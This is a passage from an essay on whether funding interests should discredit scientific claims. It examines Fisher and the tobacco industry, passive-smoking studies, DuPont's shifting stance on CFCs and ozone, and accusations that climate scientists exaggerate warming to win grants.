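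Fisher also objected that in the 1950 data, fewer of the cancer patients than of the controls said they inhaled. Doll and Hill thought patients might not have understood the question. Fisher was exasperated that they then left the question out of a survey of about 40,000 doctors, who would have understood it. His complaint was reasonable, and he was asking only for better data on inhaling.

### The arithmetic of Cornfield's answer

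The best-known reply to Fisher was the 1959 paper *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, reprinted 2009). Its six authors could have used Fisher's consultancy to dismiss his argument. Instead, they accepted that a hidden cause was possible and asked how strong it would have to be to explain the link.

By then the American Cancer Society had followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months, in a study described in *The Case Against the Cigarette* (put online in 2024). The annual death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 per 100,000, about ten times as high, among those who had.

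Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene, X, multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by r. Call the share of smokers who carry it p₁ and the share of non-smokers who carry it p₀. If people without X have a risk of 1 unit, then:

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

As r grows, the 1s matter less, and the result approaches p₁ ÷ p₀ but can never exceed it, however dangerous the gene is. The result also can't exceed r, and would equal r only if every smoker carried X and no non-smoker did.

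| Non-smokers with X | Smokers with X | X multiplies risk by | Smokers' risk compared with non-smokers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 5.0 times |
| 5% | 80% | 31 | 10 times |

For a gene or other trait to explain the tenfold difference in lung cancer in the Cancer Society's figures, it would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and would itself have to multiply the risk at least tenfold. A gene only five times as common among smokers couldn't produce that difference even if it multiplied the risk by a thousand. Nobody had found a trait that met both conditions. Cornfield and colleagues made the argument with a ninefold difference and an imaginary "hormone X".

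Other evidence made X even less plausible. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, gave lung-cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. X would therefore have to be about 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. The risk also fell in people who gave up smoking, most of all in those who had stopped for a decade or more. Giving up doesn't change a person's genes, though Fisher could have replied that people who manage to stop have different genes from people who don't. He would have had more trouble explaining the fifteenfold rise in recorded deaths over 25 years, since a population's genes can't change that fast.

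None of this is strict proof. Korteweg (1956) conceded in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* that mathematical proof would never be possible, but argued that another main cause became less likely the longer people failed to find one.

Fisher was partly right about genes. In 2008 geneticists reported variants on chromosome 15 that are linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly 30%, far too little to explain a tenfold difference between smokers and nonsmokers. Dismissing Fisher because of his fee would therefore have had mixed results. It would have kept a listener from accepting his mistaken conclusion, but it would also have left a good question unanswered.

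### Counting conclusions by funder

By the 1980s the argument had moved on to passive smoking, or breathing other people's smoke. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero's 1998 study examined 106 reviews. Authors with industry ties wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those 31 concluded that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjusting for each review's topic, year, quality of methods and whether it was peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

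That number is a ratio of odds, and it is easy to misread as a ratio of shares. The odds of a "harmless" verdict were 29 to 2 among authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 among the rest, a ratio of about 94 before any adjustment. The share of reviews reaching that verdict was only about seven times as high in the first group. The confidence interval is wide mainly because only two of the industry-tied reviews found harm.

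Of everything Barnes and Bero recorded about the reviews, including their quality scores, only industry ties predicted the conclusion. A reader who knew about an author's ties could have guessed the verdict nearly every time. This is strong evidence for discounting conclusions from authors with industry ties. It can't show whether money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have picked people who already doubted the danger.

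*Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar comparison that researchers made in 2019, using 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies without financial conflicts, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. The gap is about as large as the one for passive smoking, but it is harder to interpret. "Potential harm" is an easy standard to meet, and a study that compares vapour with cigarette smoke will produce a more favourable result than one that compares it with clean air. The long-term effects are also still unknown, so these studies can't be judged right or wrong as the passive-smoking reviews can. Gannon and colleagues aren't neutral either, since they wrote for a public-health federation that campaigns for tobacco control.

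### Lee's number and Lee's conclusion

Peter Lee, a statistician who consulted for the tobacco industry, published *Relationship of passive smoking to risk of lung cancer* with Chamberlain and Alderson in 1986. The Tobacco Research Council, an industry body, paid for the study. The researchers found 47 lifelong non-smokers with lung cancer whose spouses' smoking habits they could establish. Those married to smokers had 1.11 times the risk of those married to non-smokers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 2.39, so the data fitted anything from a halving of the risk to more than a doubling. A second analysis, of hospital interviews, gave a relative risk of 0.80.

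Lee and colleagues also combined the earlier studies by other researchers and got a relative risk of about 1.3. From all the evidence, they concluded that any effect was at most small and "may not exist at all".

Peto and Doll (1986), in an editorial titled *Passive smoking*, thought the published studies consistent with a 20% to 50% increase in risk. Doll had run the 1950 study and was one of the industry's most prominent critics. Lee (1986), the industry's consultant, replied in a letter also titled *Passive smoking* that 20% to 50% "seems reasonable" as a summary of the studies. Peto and Doll (1986) answered that their range was consistent with Lee's figure of 30%, and that the two sides differed in "emphasis rather than fact".

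They disagreed about what had produced it. Lee thought it came largely from smokers who said they didn't smoke. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so these people would be more common among the supposed non-smokers with smoking spouses. Suppose passive smoking does nothing and active smoking multiplies the risk by ten. If 5% of the "non-smokers" married to smokers secretly smoke, and 2% of those married to non-smokers do, the first group's average risk is 1.45 and the second's is 1.18. The study would then report a relative risk of 1.23 when the true figure is 1. Those percentages are invented, but real studies had this problem. In one American study the estimate fell from 1.66 to 1.31 after the researchers checked smoking histories against more sources.

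Lee also argued from dose. In one British study, non-smokers exposed to smoke had only 0.36% as much cotinine (a substance the body makes from nicotine) in their urine as smokers did, and he thought this implied an increase in risk of 1% or 2%. Peto and Doll answered that nicotine is a poor guide to cancer risk, because the smoke that drifts off a burning cigarette can contain up to 100 times as much of certain carcinogens as the smoke a smoker inhales. They added that errors could hide a risk as well as exaggerate it, since even people married to non-smokers breathe some smoke. Lee's paper had discussed only the errors that exaggerate. His letter quoted the median cotinine level, though the mean was nearly twice as high, and quoted 0.80 from his own study, though another of its analyses had given 1.33. His interest may well have influenced these choices, but readers could find each one by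 checking.

The industry's use of the study was much cruder. On 20 June 1986, before the paper came out, *The Times* reported the study under a headline that passive smoking posed no significant danger, and said that over 12,000 people were involved. Three days later the Tobacco Advisory Council sent the article to every Member of Parliament. Peto and Doll accepted that the funding agreement had protected the research itself, but warned other scientists that the industry might still use their results for its own purposes.

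Peto and Doll calculated that even a relative risk of 1.2 would mean about one extra case of lung cancer for every 1,000 people over a lifetime. That is more than 100 times the estimated risk from spending 20 years in a building containing asbestos.

Later evidence supported Lee's number but not his interpretation of it. The US Surgeon General's 2006 report put the relative risk for people married to smokers at 1.21 (interval 1.13 to 1.30) and concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer. Lee's pooled figure, from far fewer studies, had been close but slightly too high. Law (1993), reviewing a later book by Lee, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, shows how to handle such a source. He criticised the book for not disclosing that its author consulted for the industry, but still examined its argument. He found no convincing case that the risk was zero, but allowed that it might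 be about half the accepted estimate. Dismissing Lee outright scores as mixed, because his conclusion was wrong but his arithmetic was useful.

### Enstrom's charge against Samet

People can make the same charge against scientists who warn. In 2003 James Enstrom of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Geoffrey Kabat published a study of Californians whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1959. They found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from lung cancer or heart disease. The Center for Indoor Air Research, funded mainly by tobacco companies, helped fund the last stage of the work, which Enstrom and Kabat disclosed in the paper. The Cancer Society condemned the study as a "Tobacco Industry Study". In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) complains that critics had seen only the shortened version of the paper when they attacked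 it.

Enstrom then made the same charge against Jonathan Samet, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University who had called the paper "very flawed" and was senior scientific editor of the Surgeon General's 2006 report. According to Enstrom, Samet had not disclosed an award of $600,000 over three years from the Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute, which funds work on diseases that tobacco smoke causes. Samet had also testified against tobacco companies. The institute's money came from a $300 million settlement that tobacco companies paid to end a lawsuit by flight attendants, so Enstrom could say that he and Samet had both taken tobacco money.

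This is one side's account of a bitter quarrel. If it is accurate, Samet should have disclosed the award, for the same reason that Lee should have disclosed his consultancy. But the award has no bearing on the risk from passive smoking. Researchers in several countries had found that risk before the institute existed, so dismissing the warning because of Samet's award would have misled people.

In Enstrom's data, women who had never smoked but had married smokers died of lung cancer at 0.99 times the rate of women married to men who had never smoked. The confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.37, which includes both no effect and the 21% increase in the Surgeon General's report. Critics mainly objected that nearly everybody breathed other people's smoke in 1959, so the study had no unexposed comparison group. Enstrom answered with a 1999 survey in which 61.7% of the women married to men who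 had never smoked reported no regular exposure. That contradicts the claim that nearly everybody was exposed, but it leaves up to 38% of the supposedly unexposed women with some exposure, which would make any real effect look smaller.

Enstrom also complained that the Surgeon General's report left his study out. The report's stated cut-off for lung-cancer studies was 2002, though other chapters cited later work, and he suspected that the editors had chosen the date to exclude him. A pooled estimate should include every sound study, whoever paid for it. When Samet and others added Enstrom's result to an international analysis, the relative risk was 1.23, so including it weakened the evidence for the warning only slightly.

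### What the companies knew

In 1999 the US government sued the tobacco companies for racketeering. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a 1,653-page opinion in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades about smoking. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

Her findings relied heavily on the companies' own papers. In February 1953, eleven months before the *Frank Statement*, Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the research and told his employer that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that almost everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies went on saying in public that nobody had proved it.

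Kessler also found that the companies had sold low-tar cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that this was probably untrue. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) explain in *Tobacco Company Efforts* that the companies put ventilation holes in the filters, so testing machines drew in air along with the smoke and gave low readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or smoked harder, and took in as much as before. Many scientists outside the industry had accepted that low-tar cigarettes were safer, so someone who discounted the companies' claims would have done better here than someone who followed expert opinion.

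Private papers like Teague's are the closest thing in this case to a statement against interest, and smokers would have learned far more from them than from any reassurance. But most of the papers stayed secret until lawsuits forced the companies to release them in the 1990s, so for about forty years smokers heard only reassurances from the companies.

Discounting the companies' conclusions helped from 1954 onwards, and the published studies gave people a reason to go further and believe the opposite. But dismissing every figure from a scientist the industry had paid would have done harm, because it would have meant discarding Lee's pooled estimate, which supported the warning, and nearly forty years of data on Californians that the Cancer Society had begun to collect.

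## CFC producers, who first denied the ozone risk and then backed a ban

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors, the company that had also developed leaded petrol, created chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic, so manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, make foam insulation and clean electronic parts. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that by the mid-1970s the company had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

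For more than a decade, DuPont said that nobody had shown CFCs to be dangerous. In the late 1980s, it supported a treaty to limit them and promised to stop making them. Critics accused it of acting for money both times, with good reason. But distrusting DuPont helped people judge the ozone risk more accurately only while the company was playing down the danger.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, calculated where the CFCs would end up and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

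They first looked for anything near the ground that would remove the gases quickly, and found nothing. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up. Molina and Rowland estimated that the molecules would last for 40 to 150 years, slowly drifting upwards. Above about 20 kilometres, short-wave ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which then take part in two reactions:

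Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom (Cl) removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. The cycle stops temporarily when chlorine combines with hydrogen from methane, but a further reaction can release the chlorine again.

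Molina and Rowland calculated that CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above every square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Other researchers had estimated that high-flying aircraft releasing nitric oxide molecules at the same rate would reduce total ozone by 6%. The slow step of the chlorine cycle runs about six times as fast as the matching step for nitrogen.

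The paper also pointed out that CFCs take years to reach the upper atmosphere, so any ozone loss people detected would keep getting worse for some time even if production stopped. That made waiting for proof unusually risky. But the theory was still only a calculation. Nobody had measured any loss, and Molina and Rowland admitted that "essentially nothing" was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the upper atmosphere.

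### DuPont's promise of 1975

DuPont responded with an advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975. The company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Robert Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. Greenpeace (1997) reproduces the advertisement's wording and adds that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman as calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". Greenpeace was campaigning against DuPont and chose the quotations to embarrass the company, but it gave dates and publications, so readers could check them.

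In other ways DuPont behaved better than the tobacco companies. It joined other chemical firms in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research that tested the theory directly, and it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. Those figures are a fair measure of how much DuPont and its customers had at stake in whether the theory was right.

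According to an often-repeated story, an aerosol trade magazine suggested that Rowland was working for the KGB. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which had no obvious stake in spray cans, had supported the 1974 research. Rowland and Molina did eventually gain from their warning, when they shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen. But scientists win that sort of reward only if their claim survives other people's attempts to refute it, so the hope of winning is a poor motive for inventing a claim.

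In January 1975 the Council on Environmental Quality and Federal Council for Science and Technology (1975) set up a task force of US government agencies to check the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. That June, the task force recommended restricting CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. The Academy endorsed the theory in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy.

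Consumers reacted faster than officials. Aerosols accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide in 1974. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, said it would stop using CFCs, and other companies followed. Federal agencies then phased out most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments did not do the same, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US producers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban.

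### Why the reassurances looked better by 1983

The National Academy's estimates of eventual global ozone loss changed substantially as laboratories measured reaction rates more accurately. Its central estimate was roughly 7% in 1976. By 1980 it had risen to 16%, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending controls beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped to organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the controls. In reports from the early 1980s, the Academy cut its estimate to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration was already reluctant to regulate, and the proposal stalled.

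Someone in 1983 who thought the danger was exaggerated could therefore cite the country's leading scientific body rather than DuPont. DuPont's reassurances look much more foolish now than they did then.

Greenpeace quotes DuPont as saying in 1979 that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. As far as anyone knew, that was true. But the theory predicted a slow loss over many decades, which scientists probably couldn't have detected by 1979 even if the theory was right, so their failure to find a loss was only weak evidence against it.

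DuPont's wider message, that CFCs were safe enough to go on making, was false. Discounting it because DuPont made CFCs helped, because it left a listener with the Academy's estimates of ozone loss, which varied but never fell to zero. A listener who took DuPont's denials as a sign of disaster would have come closer to what happened in Antarctica than the Academy did in 1983, but only by luck, because the Academy was wrong for a reason unrelated to DuPont's honesty.

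### From the ozone hole to the 1988 phase-out

In the spring of 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica was falling steeply every southern spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or so fast. The models covered reactions between gases but left out reactions on the particles of clouds that form in the very cold air over the pole. These reactions let chlorine destroy ozone much faster. Molina and Rowland had pointed out this gap eleven years earlier, but scientists didn't yet know that it explained the loss, and they argued for two years over whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused the hole.

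DuPont changed its position during that argument. CFC use was growing again, because demand for refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to hold production at its existing level, and in September the company publicly supported an international limit. DuPont maintained in a position statement that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard", but concluded that it would be "prudent to limit" them because scientists could not determine what rate of growth was safe.

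In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by around the end of the century. Almost immediately afterwards, results came in from research flights over Antarctica, which had detected chlorine monoxide, the product of the first reaction in Molina and Rowland's cycle. This tied the hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, found that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7% to 3% overall and by up to 6% in winter. The usual models had predicted such losses only much later.

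McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report came out, he and Steed told their managers that production would have to stop almost completely, and the managers agreed in less than a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont said the treaty's 50% cut was not strict enough. A second Los Angeles Times article, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, noted that the company's letter to senators gave no date for ending production. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

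DuPont more or less kept its 1975 promise about thirteen years later. It took that long partly because the company got to decide what counted as reputable evidence. The National Academy's endorsement in 1976 wasn't enough for DuPont, which waited until ozone loss had been measured over the northern hemisphere.

### Did DuPont back the ban for profit?

After DuPont backed a ban, its critics accused it of a different motive. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine that reported critically on large companies, wrote that DuPont was "now seeking to capture the market in substitutes", and compared the company's behaviour with its earlier promotion of leaded petrol.

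There is good evidence that DuPont expected to gain. The fall in aerosol sales had left American producers with too much capacity, prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, two of the most widely used types. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Developing them would take sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. But no customer would pay those prices while CFCs were still on sale, so the substitutes needed governments to restrict CFCs. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that without such rules the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

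DuPont also wanted to avoid harsher regulation at home. In 1986, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. A treaty would be slower than the rules they feared and would bind DuPont's European rivals, who had gone on selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban.

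But profit alone doesn't explain the timing. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were already earning little in 1980, when the agency proposed the kind of ban that would have created a market for substitutes. DuPont organised the opposition, then stopped funding its own research on substitutes because the ones its scientists had found were too toxic or too expensive. A company planning to profit from a ban would hardly have done either. By 1986, however, CFC use was growing again, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer, and regulation looked likely.

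Some observers have suggested that expiring patents were the deciding factor in DuPont's support for a ban. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part. A company would say that whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence, but the suggestion itself seems to rest on speculation.

DuPont's later conduct is mixed evidence on whether it backed a ban in order to sell substitutes. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry predictions about regulation. A company interested only in selling substitutes might have welcomed an earlier date. But in 1991, when its new products were further along, DuPont encouraged the agency to speed up the phase-out. It seems to have wanted the ban to take effect at about the time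 its substitutes were ready.

The profits were also far from certain. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from selling CFCs while supplies were short. Maxwell and Briscoe, who put more weight on commercial motives than DuPont did, still concluded that the treaty required political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together.

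### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the American economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists." He observed that laws in parts of the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to help the politicians who did.

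In the case of CFCs, environmental groups were the Baptists and DuPont was the bootlegger. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and advise regulators to find and recruit companies that stand to gain from a rule.

Yandle's idea explains who supports a rule and why it passes. DuPont's profits were not evidence about whether chlorine destroys ozone, just as a bootlegger's profits are not evidence about whether alcohol damages the liver. People who use the idea to debunk a warning, as some now do when AI companies ask for regulation, need separate evidence about the danger.

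DuPont's financial interest does affect how much to learn from its change of mind. In the earlier example, a maker's admission that its product was harmful raised a listener's belief in harm from 30% to 81%. But a maker that expects to profit from a ban might call the product harmful with probability 0.8 if it were harmful and 0.6 if it were not. The same admission would then raise belief only to about 36%. Someone who suspected DuPont of wanting to sell substitutes was right to be less impressed by its 1988 announcement, but had no reason to believe in the danger less than before the announcement.

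DuPont's motive was more useful for judging the remedy it proposed. The company planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, similar chemicals that do less damage to ozone, and in 1990 it told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace CFCs in every use. Multinational Monitor objected that the substitutes still depleted ozone. Congress limited HCFCs that year and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. DuPont also planned to sell HFCs, which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

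People who discounted DuPont's case for its own substitutes were partly right. The company had oversold them, since the electronics firms managed without them. But it was right that some of them did far less harm than the CFCs they replaced. HCFC-123, for example, has less than 2% of CFC-12's effect on ozone.

### Measurements that don't depend on DuPont

Measurements of the ozone hole do not depend on whether DuPont made money from HCFCs. At the South Pole, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measure ozone with instruments carried by balloons and with an optical device on the ground that compares different wavelengths of ultraviolet light. On 17 October 2026 they found 105 Dobson units of ozone overhead, enough to form a layer about a millimetre thick at the pressure and temperature of the Earth's surface. Satellites track how far the hole extends.

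One year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the long-term trend, because the weather strongly affects its size. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around the pole kept a larger area cold enough for ozone-destroying clouds to form (NOAA, 2026). Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

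Newman and his colleagues had also published a simulation in 2009 of what would have happened without any treaty. In this "world avoided", production of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated atmosphere had lost about two thirds of the ozone it had in 1980, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

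The figure depends on the 3% growth rate, and sales might have slowed for other reasons. It is still much better evidence of averted harm than people usually have, including in the dispute over the year 2000 computer bug, because scientists can test the model's chemistry against the ozone hole that did form. Such models can be badly wrong, as the early 1980s prediction of 2% to 4% was, though that prediction understated the danger.

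Countries have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that administers the treaty. Those already in the air are declining but will take decades to disappear. Concentrations above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to their policies.

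Reports from 2026 are a little less optimistic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris, and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

By the time DuPont promised to end production, the case against CFCs rested on Molina and Rowland's chemistry, British measurements in Antarctica, aircraft detections of chlorine monoxide and an international review of ozone records. DuPont did hope to sell substitutes, but anyone who dismissed the danger for that reason would have been wrong about the ozone layer, so the dismissal counts as misleading.

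## Climate scientists accused of warning to win grants

When DuPont warned about CFCs, critics could point to the substitutes it hoped to sell. Climate scientists have no product to sell, so people who distrust their warnings say that alarm brings in research money. The charge is partly right about how governments fund science, but people who relied on it reached the wrong conclusion about the climate.

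### Lindzen's version of the charge

The charge dates back to at least 1990, when a British television documentary, *The Greenhouse Conspiracy*, suggested that frightening forecasts helped scientists to win funds. Its best-known advocate is Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In April 2006 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that people "with a vested interest in alarm" were hyping ambiguous findings. He asked who pays for science "where there is nothing really alarming". He wrote that US federal spending on climate research had risen from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion, while scientists who dissented had lost their grants.

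Lindzen (2008), in *Climate Science*, gave a fuller version that doesn't require any scientist to lie. He argued that after the Second World War, Americans paid for science out of gratitude for radar and penicillin, so scientists earned more support by solving problems. By the end of the 1960s, scientists believed that funding depended on fear, whether of the Soviet Union or of cancer. In his account, scientists funded out of fear have little reason to solve the problem, because the money may stop when they do. Universities take part of each grant as overhead, so their administrators press for more and larger grants. Small councils speak for scientific societies with thousands of members, so a few committed people can give a whole profession an official position.

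Lindzen allowed that this arrangement might not be corrupt in itself, only vulnerable to corruption. He named John Firor, an administrator at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research who spoke publicly about the dangers of warming and had chaired the board of the campaign group Environmental Defense from 1975 to 1980. He also named Michael Oppenheimer, who worked for the same group before becoming a professor at Princeton University. Lindzen also cited a memoir about a 1980 meeting at which the heads of two leading climate laboratories asked a national board to censure Sherwood Idso, a critic of their models. Another member objected that science should settle the question, and the board dropped the matter. So some of the people giving warnings were committed environmentalists, and some wanted to punish a critic.

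Politicians took up the charge. By December 2008 a US congressman's official web page, *Global Warming*, was quoting the 2006 article. Lindzen repeated the charge in 2015, when *Top MIT Scientist* (Bastasch 2015) quoted him on the "billions of dollars" that had gone into studies supporting alarm. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", a much cruder accusation than Lindzen's.

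Many people find some version of the accusation plausible. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of American adults said climate scientists' desire to advance their careers influenced their findings most of the time. About as many said the best available evidence did.

If Lindzen were entirely right, climate scientists would have warned of danger whether or not there was any. Their warning would then be no evidence of danger, like that of the consultant in the first section who always warns, but listeners would still have had some physics to go on. Since the 1860s, scientists have studied how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. RealClimate points out that modern absorption data go back to US Air Force calculations for heat-seeking missiles in the 1950s. The Air Force wanted the missiles to work and had no interest in climate alarm.

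### Does alarm pay?

American universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and a grant can cover part of the summer. Most grant money goes to students, assistants, equipment and overhead. Large grants don't make professors rich, but they can help them run a bigger group, publish more and win promotion, so professors do have a career interest in getting them. That interest is stronger for researchers on "soft money", whose whole salary comes from grants.

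It is harder to show that alarm in particular wins grants. RealClimate's *Open Thread on Lindzen Op-Ed in WSJ* (2006) replied that there was no evidence for this, and that continuing uncertainty was what attracted money. The bloggers were climate scientists defending their own field, so their word alone shouldn't count for much. But readers can assess for themselves an argument in *Lindzen* by Kirk-Davidoff (2006), who had once written a paper with Lindzen. He noted that anyone who wanted to stifle dissent would want less funding for climate research, since more research gives dissenters more chances to be proved right. Scientists who call a question settled also give governments a reason to stop paying them and hire engineers instead. A scientist who cared only about grants would do better to say that the danger might be large but that nobody could be sure without further study.

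Lindzen was probably right that a finding of low risk would have cost the field money, since spending rose as governments became worried. But the funders didn't always want alarming findings. The US administration that was spending $1.7 billion in 2006 had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gases, five years earlier. It would have been glad to hear that warming was harmless. In 2025 the US Department of Energy commissioned a report from five researchers known for doubting how dangerous warming is. Oil and coal companies have also been willing to pay for reassurance.

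A scientist who showed that carbon dioxide barely warms the planet would become famous and save governments a great deal of money. Dissent didn't ruin Lindzen, who kept his chair at MIT until he retired, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences and was a lead author of a major UN climate assessment published in 2001. But he had made his name before the dispute began, so his career is weak evidence of how a young dissenter would fare.

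### The emails of 2009

In November 2009 somebody posted online a large collection of emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which compiles one of the main records of global temperature. In the most notorious email, from 1999, the unit's director Phil Jones wrote of using "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". "Mike" was Michael Mann, an American climatologist who had published a reconstruction of past temperatures in the journal *Nature*. The decline was in tree-ring data that suggested cooling after 1960, when thermometers were recording warming. Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring curve for a graph on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report.

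The emails made people suspect that the scientists had altered or withheld data, and several inquiries looked at whether they had. In March 2010 a House of Commons committee published *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit*, which cleared Jones of hiding or manipulating data. In April a panel under Lord Oxburgh found no impropriety but called the scientists disorganised, as WeatherWatch reported in *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty*.

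The fullest British inquiry, *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), found that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. It found nothing in their behaviour that might undermine the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It called the 1999 graph misleading because the report containing it hadn't explained how Jones had put it together. The reviewers also downloaded public weather-station readings and calculated a global trend in less than two days, and their result was much the same as the unit's.

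The reviewers were harsher about secrecy. Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA's actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010) quotes their finding that the unit had been "unhelpful and defensive" in response to reasonable freedom of information requests. Physics Today's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty* reports that they found a "consistent pattern" of failing to be open. Sceptics who had complained for years that the unit wouldn't share its data were right.

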